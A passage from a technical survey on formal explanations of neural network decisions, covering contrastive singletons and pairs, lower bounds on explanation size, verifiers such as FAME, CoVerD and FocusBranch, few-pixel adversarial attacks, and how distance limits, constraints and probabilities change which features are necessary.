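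In the example, suppose $b$ is free and the attempt to free $c$ returns an input with $b = c = 0$. Feature $c$ must stay fixed, so we set it back to 1 and leave $b$ at 0. The sum is now 6, and lowering $d$ to 0 reduces it to 5, so $d$ is a local singleton even though the explanation $\{a, b\}$ does not contain it. Feature $a$ is also a local singleton, but $e$ is not.

Returning $c$ to its original value is essential because the network already rejects the input when $b$ and $c$ are both 0, so every feature, including $e$, would pass as a local singleton. Read literally, the pseudocode of Bassan and Katz contains this error. It fixes the remaining features at their values in the flipped input, including the changed value of the feature just tested, so each query automatically returns SAT. Their description in words, which fixes the freed features at "bad" values, is consistent with the correct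 version.

Local singletons can help even when there are no singletons or pairs. In the vote that needs 10 of 20 binary features, the process can free ten features, but trying to free an eleventh returns an input with eleven zeros. If the eleventh is set back to 1 and the ten free features stay at 0, exactly ten votes remain, so changing any one of them flips the result. The program can confirm the other nine features by running the classifier once for each.

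Bassan and Katz also suggest letting the freed features vary slightly around their values in $w$, which finds more flips but makes the query harder. When they switched off one speed-up at a time, they found that local singletons contributed most to the number of features settled, while binary search helped most in finding small explanations early.

### A flip proves more easily than a guarantee

Confirming a singleton or a local singleton takes only an input that flips the decision and one run of the network to check it, so no solver is needed. The input can come from any source. Showing that no such input exists takes more than one run.

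| Claim | Evidence needed | Can a heuristic search supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every explanation contains feature $i$ | an input that flips the decision by changing only $i$ | yes |
| Every explanation has at least $k$ features | enough flips that change few features | yes |
| $E$ is an explanation | an UNSAT result with all other features free | no |
| $E$ is minimal | that UNSAT result and a flip for each feature in $E$ | only the flips |

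*Adversarial attacks*, studied in machine-learning security, search for a small change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. *Sparse* attacks change only a few features. The changed features form a contrastive set, so any successful attack can contribute to a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. If an attack misses a change that would flip the prediction, the bound may be weaker but is still valid. A failed attack doesn't prove that the unchanged features form an explanation, because it may have missed such a change.

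An attack often changes more features than it needs to. A program can shrink the set as it would a solver's witness, by restoring one feature at a time, but it runs the network instead of making a query. Suppose an attack on the example sets $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ to 0, which gives a sum of 4. Restoring $e$ leaves the sum at 4, and then restoring $d$ raises it to 5. Neither change brings back the approval, so both features can go back to 1. Restoring either $b$ or $c$ as well would bring it back, so four runs reduce the attack to the pair $\{b, c\}$. For continuous features, the remaining set is still contrastive but may not be minimal, since other values might flip the decision with fewer changes.

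Attacks that change only a few pixels succeed on many images. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest attack it could find on each image before trying to prove that none exists. For one network with 512 neurons, which classified all 100 test digits correctly, the smallest known attack changed at most three pixels on 10 images and at most five on 43. One such attack proves only that every explanation contains at least one of the changed pixels. A useful lower bound on the size of an explanation requires many attacks, preferably with few pixels in common.

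La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, used sparse attacks to speed up the exact search for a minimum explanation. Their networks classified short texts as positive or negative, using the words as features. An explanation was a set of words that guaranteed the classification under limited changes to the numerical vectors representing the other words. In their tests, the implicit hitting set search often failed to converge.

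Each round therefore also includes a batch of attacks. These attacks pick some of the free words at random, shift their vectors in a direction that harms the classification, and keep the changes that succeed. They then try again with fewer words. The batch replaces many solver queries, and the small sets of words it finds make the hitting set grow faster. A verifier still has to confirm the final explanation with an UNSAT result.

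La Malfa and colleagues give run times for five texts. Using attacks reduced the time from 87.66 to 8.67 seconds for "insanely hilarious!" and from 114.99 to 10.49 seconds for "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected". The other three searches hit a two-hour limit without attacks but took 79, 159 and 1,521 seconds with them. The five texts were chosen as examples, so they do not show the typical speedup. A different exact algorithm, which looks for the largest set of words that can be left free, was even faster on three of the five.

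*FAME* uses attacks at the end of a search. After its bounds have freed as many features as they can, it attacks the remaining ones individually to find those that must stay, and leaves the undecided ones to VeriX+, a 2024 tool that also frees blocks by binary search. (According to *FAME*, VeriX+ is much faster than the method of Bassan and Katz.)

A solver with a time limit may find neither a flip nor a proof that none exists. When a query times out, the upper-bounding process has to keep the feature fixed. The fixed features still form an explanation, but it may not be minimal. De Palma and Urban ran such a search on networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, with 60 seconds per query. After several hours per image, it had found no flips, so it had not shown that any of the features it kept were needed.

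They instead let the undecided features vary in all later queries, which makes flips easier to find. FaVeX then reports separately which features it kept because of a flip and which because of a timeout. These flips are weaker evidence than those behind local singletons, because they may depend on the undecided features. In De Palma and Urban's example with nine features, the ordinary search proves that feature 8 can vary and ends with the explanation $\{6, 7, 9\}$. The new search leaves feature 7 undecided, finds a flip when it lets feature 8 vary as well, and lists feature 8 as decisive.

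### One UNSAT result for a whole block

The lower-bounding process can also save queries by testing features in blocks. If freeing a block of features cannot flip the decision, no subset of the block can flip it. One UNSAT result for 30 pixels therefore rules out 30 singletons and 435 pairs. This helps to show that the list of singletons and pairs is complete, but it does not raise the lower bound, which depends only on flips.

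In the example, six pairs remain after the singleton $a$ is set aside. Freeing $c$, $d$ and $e$ together leaves a sum of at least 6, so one query rules out three of them. Only the three pairs that contain $b$ still need testing.

To rule out every pair in a large image, the blocks have to be chosen so that each pair lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a *covering design*. A small example is the Fano plane, which arranges seven points in seven blocks of three:

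$$\{1,2,4\},\ \{2,3,5\},\ \{3,4,6\},\ \{4,5,7\},\ \{1,5,6\},\ \{2,6,7\},\ \{1,3,7\}.$$

Each of the 21 pairs of points lies in exactly one block. A larger design of the same type has 871 points and 871 blocks of 30 points each. Removing 87 points gives a covering design for 784 pixels. If the query for every block returned UNSAT, 871 queries would rule out all 306,936 pairs of pixels.

In practice, some blocks will return SAT. A block that contains a singleton always does, so it makes sense to find the singletons first and leave them out of the blocks. Other blocks that return SAT may contain a pair or only a larger contrastive set, and the program has to divide them further to find out which. The more contrastive sets a decision has, the less the blocks shorten the search.

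Verifiers for few-pixel attacks already work this way. They try to prove that no change to at most $t$ pixels can flip a decision, or in the terms used here, that the decision has no contrastive set of $t$ or fewer features. A 784-pixel image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five, so testing each set is impractical. A verifier called Calzone introduced covering designs to this problem in 2023. It tests each block with a fast method that can prove that no flip is possible, but sometimes fails to prove this even when it is true. If the method fails, Calzone covers the block with smaller blocks, and it uses an exact solver only for blocks of $t$ pixels.

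The best covering designs exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 is usually not one of them. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents CoVerD, a verifier that starts from a larger design and deletes the points that do not correspond to a pixel, which leaves blocks of different sizes. If only points 1 to 4 of the Fano plane remain, the blocks $\{1,2,4\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{3,4\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ cover all six pairs. The other three blocks shrink to single points, so the program can ignore them.

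Larger blocks require fewer queries, but the fast method fails on more of them. In one run, CoVerD had to check that no change to any four pixels would alter the decision. It could use 137,561 blocks with an average of 41 pixels or 292,561 blocks with an average of 34. In samples, the fast method succeeded on 66 percent of blocks with 41 pixels and 94 percent of blocks with 34. CoVerD chose the smaller blocks and finished in 23.5 minutes, with 659,326 calls to the fast method and none to the exact solver. Shapira and colleagues report that CoVerD confirms robust decisions on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

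FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' verifier, can handle changed pixels that do not all lie in one block. Each of its subproblems has a set of focus pixels and a limit on how many pixels outside that set may change. For changes to at most five pixels, one subproblem might have a single focus pixel and allow any four others to change. Proving that subproblem safe rules out about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels at once, and 784 such subproblems cover every possible change.

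To bound a subproblem without listing those sets, the program first computes a linear lower bound on the winning margin. Changing five pixels can lower a linear function by at most the sum of the five largest drops that individual pixels can cause. In the subproblem for $p$, the largest possible drop is the drop from $p$ plus the four largest drops among the other pixels, which is smaller unless $p$ is among the top five. If the bound is still too weak, the program adds another focus pixel, or covers a large focus set with smaller ones.

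Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 740 combinations of a network and an image for which they knew of no attack with five or fewer pixels. FocusBranch proved that no such attack exists for 641 of them, within 30 minutes each. CoVerD proved this for 100, and a later version that also limits the number of changed pixels within each block proved it for 375. The difference was largest for fully connected networks, where FocusBranch proved 367 cases, the later version of CoVerD proved 179, and the original version proved 1. The networks tested had at most a few thousand neurons.

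In each of the 641 successful cases, any 779 of the 784 pixels form an explanation, so there are no contrastive singletons or pairs. Singletons and pairs therefore give a lower bound of 0 on explanation size, and only contrastive sets of six or more pixels can raise it.

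## What experiments on trained networks have measured

Singletons and pairs give a useful lower bound only for decisions that have them. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found that many decisions of the image classifiers of their time had singletons. Changing the colour of one pixel per image fooled each of three networks more than 60 percent of the time on one set of test images.

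### How often one pixel is enough

The attack uses *differential evolution*, a search method that improves a population of candidates over many rounds. Each candidate specifies one pixel and a new colour for it. The program starts with 400 candidates and combines them at random into 400 new ones. A new candidate replaces an old one if it moves the network's output further towards a wrong class. The search runs for up to 100 rounds. It needs only the network's output probabilities.

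Su and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They used two versions of the test images. The version from the competition site Kaggle contains rotated, blurred and noisy copies, and their sample from it included images the networks already misclassified. Their sample from the original version included only images the networks classified correctly.

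| Network | Kaggle images, attack | Kaggle images, random changes | Original images, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The last column is the better estimate of how many decisions have a contrastive singleton, because every success there changed a correct decision. On larger photos from ImageNet, changing one pixel could make the network AlexNet misclassify about 16 percent of images.

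These rates are lower bounds. A CIFAR-10 image allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes, and the attack tried fewer than 100,000 per image, so it may have missed some that work.

The lower bound depends on how many singletons each decision has, so the rates don't determine it either. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents DeepCheck, a tool that counted singletons for some images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. It found one pixel that could flip the decision alone for an image of a 2, and 47 for an image of a 7. Every explanation of the second decision therefore has at least 47 pixels, while the lower bound for the first is only one pixel. DeepCheck also found two-pixel attacks in which neither pixel could flip the decision alone.

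Evidence on newer kinds of network is limited. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) includes a test on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Changing one input value by up to a quarter of its range left the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 97 percent. A stronger attack that changed 2.8 values on average reduced it to 92 percent.

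The one-value attack is weak evidence that transformers have few singletons. It took a single step and tried one of 150,528 input values, whereas Su and colleagues tried thousands of changes per image and let the pixel take any colour. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and criticized the field for relying on toy benchmarks and inconsistent metrics. They list the vulnerability of transformers among the questions that still need research.

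### A colour pixel is three inputs

A one-pixel attack may change a pixel's red, green and blue values, so whether it finds a contrastive singleton depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the attacked pixel is a contrastive singleton and belongs to every explanation. If the features are the 3,072 colour values, the attack finds a contrastive set of up to three features, and every explanation contains at least one of them.

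Treating each colour value, rather than each pixel, as a feature does not reduce the lower bound. Suppose separate attacks succeed on 20 different pixels. The 20 sets of colour values do not overlap, so every explanation contains at least 20 colour values, just as it would contain at least 20 pixels if pixels were the features. But 20 is a much smaller share of 3,072 colour values than of 1,024 pixels, so the bound is likely to be further from the size of the minimum explanation.

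A proof that a network withstands every five-pixel change also proves that it withstands every change to five colour values, because changing five colour values affects at most five pixels.

Such proofs exist for small networks, including the five-pixel proofs from FocusBranch. Shapira and colleagues also tested their verifier CoVerD on three networks, using ten images per network and changes to five or six pixels. Within five hours per case, it settled 73 percent of the cases as robust or not robust, and it proved some decisions robust to every six-pixel change in at most 42 minutes. For those decisions, the bound from singletons and pairs is zero, and more search time can't improve it.

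### How tight the bound was on small networks

Bassan and Katz measured the bound on two networks, one trained on MNIST digits and the other on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. Each network had only 40 hidden neurons. The first classified 96.6 percent of the digits correctly, and the second classified 87.6 percent of the clothes correctly.

For each network, Bassan and Katz chose the 100 inputs with the lowest confidence, measured as the margin between the winning class and the runner-up. They ran the queries with Marabou, an exact verifier, on a single processor core and limited each run to an hour.

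They first compared their search with the earlier method of Ignatiev and colleagues, which tests one feature at a time. The original program was not available, so they wrote a version of it that used the same verifier and LIME ranking as their search. On MNIST, the new search settled 40.4 percent more features on average within the one-hour limit. Its explanations were 9.7 percent smaller, and it timed out on 10 percent fewer inputs.

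The second experiment measured the approximation ratio, the size of the explanation divided by the lower bound.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that finished within an hour | 16% | 100% |
| Average time per run | 3,264.5 seconds | 140.8 seconds |
| Average ratio | 1.61 | 1.19 or 1.23 |

Bassan and Katz give the Fashion-MNIST ratio as 1.19 in the main text and 1.23 in an appendix, without explaining the difference. The main text gives the ratio after an hour, so the lower bound may have kept rising after the search for an explanation ended.

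The lower bound rose steeply while the search was finding singletons and levelled off once the search moved on to pairs. If a digit had no singletons, the solver would have to answer about 85 queries per second to test all 306,936 pairs in an hour.

Most of the MNIST runs had not finished when the hour ended, so 1.61 does not measure how much larger a minimal explanation is than a minimum one. In an unfinished run, the explanation still contains pixels that the search has not tested, and the lower bound may be missing pairs. More time could only reduce the ratio. But if Bassan and Katz used the size of the greedy vertex cover as the lower bound, the correct MNIST ratio could be as high as 3.22.

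### Uncertain decisions make the bound look better

Bassan and Katz chose uncertain decisions because people are most likely to want explanations for them, and because explanations of such decisions tend to be larger. But this choice also favours singletons, because changing one pixel is more likely to change the decision when the top class scores only slightly higher than the next.

In the example network, the input has a weighted sum of 8, and the network approves when the sum exceeds 5.5. The approval becomes less certain as this threshold rises and more certain as it falls.

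| Threshold | Singletons | Pairs | Lower bound | Size of minimum explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 | $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ | none | 4 | 4 |
| 5.5 | $a$ | $\{b, c\}$, $\{b, d\}$ | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | none | none | 0 | 1 |

With the threshold at 1.5, fixing $a$ alone guarantees the approval, but flipping the approval takes at least three changes. The lower bound is then zero, so the approximation ratio is undefined. A sample of confident decisions could contain many such cases, and an average ratio would be meaningless for them.

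A large number of singletons also keeps the ratio low, even when the search for an explanation does badly. If 600 of 784 pixels are singletons, even the trivial explanation containing every pixel has a ratio of at most $784/600$, or about 1.31. Bassan and Katz report that Fashion-MNIST decisions had larger explanations and shorter runs than MNIST decisions, as expected if more of the Fashion-MNIST pixels were singletons. The better ratio for Fashion-MNIST may therefore come from having more singletons rather than from a better search.

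The two ratios show that, for uncertain decisions of two tiny networks, singletons and pairs can come within a small factor of the minimum. The ratios are poor evidence about confident decisions or larger networks.

### Merging neurons to make queries cheaper

Later systems mostly gave up on the lower bound and tried to find minimal explanations faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* replaces the network with a smaller one by merging neurons that behave similarly. It tracks the error this causes, so the smaller network outputs a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest score of the actual class is above the highest score of every other class, the fixed features are an explanation for the original network too.

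In a toy network with three features and two classes, fixing features 2 and 3 keeps the score of class 1 between 15 and 22 and that of class 2 between 46 and 55, so the network always predicts class 2. Merging three hidden neurons into one widens the ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. These still don't overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove that features 2 and 3 explain the prediction.

Fixing feature 3 alone also guarantees class 2, but the ranges in the merged network are now 4–28 and 17–59. Because they overlap, the program looks for an input that changes the merged network's prediction and runs the original network on it. If the original network's prediction changes too, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the toy network, separating one of the three neurons from the other two narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55,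 which proves that feature 3 is an explanation by itself.

The search ends with the same explanation as a search on the original network, but sooner. Merging reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the time fell from about six and a half hours to less than three. The difference is larger when both searches stop early. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the explanations averaged 204 pixels with merging and 409 without.

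*Explaining, Fast and Slow* also tested two heuristic methods, Anchors and SIS, that check a set of features by sampling. Anchors took about half a second per digit, but only 25 percent of its sets were explanations, compared with 22 percent for SIS. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3 percent for Anchors and 0 percent for SIS.

### Smaller explanations, still without a lower bound

*FAME* uses linear bounds to free whole blocks of features, then passes the remaining features to the exact tool VeriX+. Both methods therefore produce a minimal explanation in the following comparison, which gives averages for four networks. Features could change by at most 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB, on a scale from 0 to 1.

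| Network | VeriX+ alone | *FAME*, then VeriX+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 features, 13.9 s | 224.4 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 features, 56.7 s | 113.5 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 features, 56.2 s | 332.7 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 features, 185.0 s | 322.4 features, 138.1 s |

*FAME* describes its explanations as consistently smaller, but they were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network. These runs took seconds, while Bassan and Katz's MNIST runs took most of an hour, but the times are hard to compare because the fully connected MNIST network had only 20 hidden neurons and its input pixels could change only slightly.

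The table gives indirect evidence about the size of minimum explanations. On the convolutional MNIST network, they had at most 113.5 pixels on average, so the minimal explanations from VeriX+ were at least 1.4 times as large on average. It is unknown how far *FAME*'s own explanations are from the minimum, because finding out would require a lower bound.

*FAME* measures a "distance to minimality", meaning the distance to a minimal explanation rather than a minimum one. After the linear bounds and a round of attacks, an average of 44 pixels were still undecided on the fully connected MNIST network. Any of them might have been removable, so 44 is a worst-case distance. The exact search reduced the average explanation only from 225.1 to 224.4 pixels.

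The largest network in *FAME*'s tests was ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and classifies CIFAR-10 photos. Each pixel counted as one feature, and its three colour values could change together by up to 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. One round of *FAME*'s bounds freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeating the calculation, with tighter bounds after each round, freed 476 pixels in about 32 minutes, leaving 548 in the explanation.

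*FAME*, however, reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete method. That method includes the repeated rounds and adds a step that can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images. By either average, the explanations contain more than half of the image, and nobody knows how many of those pixels are needed.

### Networks whose minimum can be computed

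Another way to get small explanations is to build networks that are easier to explain. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks that process each feature separately and add up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Each $f_i$ is a small neural network with one input, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. With two classes, the network outputs class 1 when $f(x) \ge 0$. The functions $f_i$ can have any shape, but the effect of one feature never depends on another.

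Suppose the input $v$ gets class 1. Let $\Delta_i$ be the most that freeing feature $i$ can lower the total, which is $f_i(v_i)$ minus the lowest value of $f_i$. Because the effects add up, a set $E$ is an explanation exactly when

$$\sum_{i \notin E} \Delta_i \le f(v).$$

A minimum explanation therefore frees as many features as fit within $f(v)$, starting with those that have the smallest drops. This is the sorting method that works for a single neuron, except that each drop now has to come from a small network.

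The algorithm needs only the order of the drops, not their exact sizes. For each $f_i$, a series of verification queries narrows down its lowest value, and the queries for different features can run in parallel. The queries stop once the ranges for the drops no longer overlap. A binary search through the sorted list then finds how many features can be left free. For 784 features, this search takes about ten queries on the whole network. The resulting explanation is proved to be minimum. In the experiments, this method was faster than the usual search for a minimal explanation in the same networks, even though finding a minimal explanation is an easier problem.

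Singletons and pairs are easy to find in these networks too. Feature $i$ is a singleton if $\Delta_i > f(v)$, and two features that are not singletons form a pair if their drops sum to more than $f(v)$. If no drop is larger than half of $f(v)$, there are no singletons or pairs, and the lower bound is zero even if the minimum explanation has hundreds of features.

However, an additive network can't represent interactions between features, such as a symptom that matters only in older patients. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add functions of several features to the sum. They prove that finding a minimum explanation then becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for general networks, even if each function takes at most a fixed number of features.

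If the functions share few features, the algorithm still finds a minimum explanation. Otherwise, it can search for the smallest set that passes a stricter test, in which a free feature may take different values in different functions at the same time.

Their example uses two functions of three binary features, $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$ and $f_{23}(x_2, x_3)$, and the input $(1, 0, 1)$. With features 1 and 3 fixed, the functions give $-2$ and $3$ when $x_2 = 0$, and $3$ and $-2$ when $x_2 = 1$. The total is 1 in both cases, so $\{1, 3\}$ is an explanation. The stricter test also allows $x_2 = 0$ in the first function and $x_2 = 1$ in the second, which gives a total of $-4$, so $\{1, 3\}$ fails that test.

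Every set that passes the stricter test is an explanation, but the smallest such set may be larger than the minimum explanation. Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine benchmarks. The explanations were much smaller than those from the usual one-feature-at-a-time search, and the networks were much more accurate than additive networks without interactions.

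## How allowed values, constraints and probabilities change which features are necessary

The example network approves when $4a + 2b + c + d$ exceeds 5.5. When every feature is 1 and $a$ may fall to 0.375 or below, changing $a$ alone can flip the approval, so $a$ is a contrastive singleton. If each feature may move by at most 0.45, $a$ can fall only to 0.55. The sum is then 6.2 and the network still approves, so $a$ is no longer a contrastive singleton.

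To flip the approval, the freed features have to lower the sum by at least 2.5. Feature $a$ can now lower it by 1.8, $b$ by 0.9, and $c$ and $d$ by 0.45 each. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$, and the minimal explanations are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$. Restricting the range of values has made $a$ sufficient but no longer necessary, although the network, the input and the class are the same.

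### Explanations within a distance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define *distance-restricted* explanations, which only have to hold for inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the actual one:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i \;\wedge\; \lVert x - v \rVert \le \epsilon\Big) \rightarrow N(x) = c.$$

The same distance limit applies to contrastive sets. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that monotonicity and the hitting-set duality still hold. The earlier proofs still work because they only require explanations and contrastive sets to refer to the same allowed inputs. Therefore, if changing one feature alone can flip the decision within the distance, that feature belongs to every explanation for that distance. If no input within the distance gets another class, there are no contrastive sets, and the only minimal explanation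 is the empty set, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) point out in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*.

The lists for the example change several times as the limit on each feature grows:

| Largest move per feature | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | none | $\emptyset$ |
| 0.32 | $\{a, b, c, d\}$ | $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c\}$, $\{d\}$ |
| 0.36 | $\{a, b, c\}$, $\{a, b, d\}$ | $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c, d\}$ |
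| 0.45 | $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c, d\}$ | $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$, $\{b, d\}$ |
| 0.55 | $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c\}$, $\{a, d\}$ | $\{a\}$, $\{b, c, d\}$ |
| 0.7 | $\{a\}$, $\{b, c, d\}$ | $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c\}$, $\{a, d\}$ |
| 1 | $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$, $\{b, d\}$ | $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c, d\}$ |

A larger distance limit allows every input that a smaller one allows, so contrastive sets, including singletons, stay contrastive as the limit grows. But a set may stop counting as a contrastive pair, because one of its features may become able to flip the decision alone, as happens to $\{a, b\}$ when the limit reaches 0.625.

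In Huang and Marques-Silva's two-feature example, a contrastive pair at distance 0.5 splits into two contrastive singletons at distance 1. The number of minimal explanations falls from two, each containing one feature, to one containing both. This contradicts their claim that the number never falls as the distance grows.

An explanation that holds when features can change by up to a given distance also holds for every smaller distance. The short explanations that *FAME* found for changes of at most 0.05 may not hold for larger changes. A lower bound on explanation size that is found for a small distance also applies to every larger distance. For example, if changing one pixel by 0.05 changes the network's decision, that pixel belongs to every explanation for the full range of brightness.

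The choice of distance measure also affects which features are necessary. In another example by Huang and Marques-Silva, the class is 1 when $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, and the input is $(1, 1, 1)$. Without a limit on the changes, each of the three features can flip the class alone. If the changes may total at most 1.5, only feature 1 can flip it, and $\{1\}$ is the only minimal explanation. If each feature may change by up to 1.5, features 2 and 3 can both rise to 2.5, which makes $\{2, 3\}$ a contrastive pair. The minimal explanations are then $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{1, 3\}$.

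Distance can also mean the number of changed features. If at most two features may change, every minimal contrastive set is a singleton or a pair. By duality, the lower bound of Bassan and Katz is then the exact size of the minimum explanation. For the vote in which 10 of 20 features must be 1, the bound of 0 is correct under this limit, because no two changes can flip the result.

A distance limit also makes queries easier to answer. Huang and Marques-Silva explained decisions of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. By their account, earlier exact methods could handle only about 20 neurons. Explanations took longer to compute with a distance limit of 0.1 than with one of 0.05.

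### Values and combinations that never occur

The usual definition, which *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) also uses, lets each free feature take any value in its own range, regardless of the other features' values, so it allows combinations that may never occur. Suppose a bank approves a 25-year-old applicant, and changing the years of employment alone flips the decision only at 30 years or more. The query returns SAT and the years of employment count as necessary, even though the witness is impossible, since a 25-year-old cannot have worked for 30 years.

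Heuristic methods such as LIME change an input in many ways and observe the results. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) object in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* that some of the changed inputs may be impossible, and that "we might not care as much about their classification outcome". The same objection applies to a formal explanation whose allowed inputs include impossible ones.

One reply is that a guarantee has to cover every allowed input. If a typing error or a fraudulent application can put 30 years into the form, the network will process that value, and an explanation that omits the years of employment would guarantee an approval that the applicant might not get. Likewise, an attacker can put the odd-coloured pixel of a one-pixel attack into an image, even though such a pixel may never occur in a natural photo.

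I think this reply succeeds only if such inputs can actually reach the network.

 

The witness contains the exact values that flip the decision, so a person can judge whether those values are possible. If not, they can add a constraint that excludes the values and run the query through the solver again.

### Explanations under constraints

A constraint $\mathcal{C}$ is a condition that every realistic input satisfies. An explanation under constraints has to guarantee the class only for inputs that satisfy $\mathcal{C}$, and a contrastive set needs a witness that satisfies it. Izza and Marques-Silva combine a constraint and a distance limit in one query, which asks for an input $x$ with

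$$\mathcal{C}(x) \;\wedge\; \lVert x - v \rVert \le \epsilon \;\wedge\; N(x) \neq c.$$

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives a small example in which a constraint removes a singleton. A classifier with two binary features outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and the input is $(0, 0)$. Changing either feature alone flips the class, so the only explanation is $\{1, 2\}$. If $(1, 0)$ is impossible, as it would be if feature 1 meant "is pregnant" and feature 2 meant "is a woman", feature 1 can no longer change alone, but feature 2 still can. Fixing feature 2 at 0 forces feature 1 to be 0 as well, so the only minimal explanation is then $\{2\}$.

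A constraint only removes inputs, so it can make a necessary feature unnecessary, but not the reverse. Every explanation still holds, although it may no longer be minimal.

However, constraints can produce explanations that have little to do with how the classifier works. In another example from Cooper and Amgoud, the classifier reads only feature 1 and outputs 1 when it is 0. The input is again $(0, 0)$, and $(1, 0)$ is again impossible. We therefore can't change feature 1 without also changing feature 2, so the pair $\{1, 2\}$ replaces the singleton $\{1\}$. The minimal explanations are $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, even though the classifier ignores feature 2.

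A decision can have very many such explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of 21 binary features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are 1. If all 21 features are 1, fixing any 10 of the first 20 guarantees the class. The decision then has 184,757 minimal explanations, and only one of them contains the feature the classifier uses.

Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing the *coverage* of explanations, meaning the set of possible inputs that match the fixed values. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. In the case with two features, fixing feature 1 at 0 covers $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while fixing feature 2 at 0 covers only $(0, 0)$, so only $\{1\}$ remains. In the case with 21 features, only the explanation with the last feature remains. However, comparing coverage makes finding an explanation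 computationally harder.

Coverage cannot distinguish between features that are exact copies of each other. Suppose $e$ always equals $a$ in the example network. Then $a$ can't change alone, and the minimal contrastive sets are $\{a, e\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$. Both $\{a, b\}$ and $\{b, e\}$ are minimum explanations and cover the same inputs, although $e$ has weight 0.

Constraints between features can change the result of a discrimination check. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) divides features into protected ones, such as gender or race, and unprotected ones, and bases the fairness of a decision on whether it has a fair explanation. Suppose a fair explanation is one without protected features, $a$ is gender, and $e$ is a title that always matches it. Every explanation contains gender if the constraint is left out, but including it makes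 $\{b, e\}$ an explanation without gender. The decision then counts as fair, even though the network uses gender directly and does not use the title.

Constraints also break the earlier rule that a feature is either necessary for at least one input or irrelevant to all of them. When $a$ and $e$ are copies, neither can change alone, so neither is necessary for any input, but both are relevant to the approval.

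An extreme constraint allows only the inputs in a dataset. Cooper and Amgoud show that using a sample makes explanations much easier to find, but the explanations for different inputs may no longer be consistent with each other. Continuous features can also make explanations trivial. If no two people in the dataset have exactly the same income, fixing the income leaves only one input, so income alone counts as an explanation of every decision.

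### Decisions that hold with high probability

A constraint treats each input as either possible or impossible. Probabilistic explanations instead weight inputs by how likely they are. A set $E$ is *$\delta$-sufficient* if

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[N(z) = c \;\big|\; z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in E\big] \ge \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over inputs. If there are finitely many inputs and each has a positive probability, the 1-sufficient sets are exactly the explanations.

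Allowing rare exceptions can make explanations much shorter. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, use a classifier with 1,000 binary features that outputs 1 when

$$1000x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + \dots + x_{1000} \ge 1250.$$

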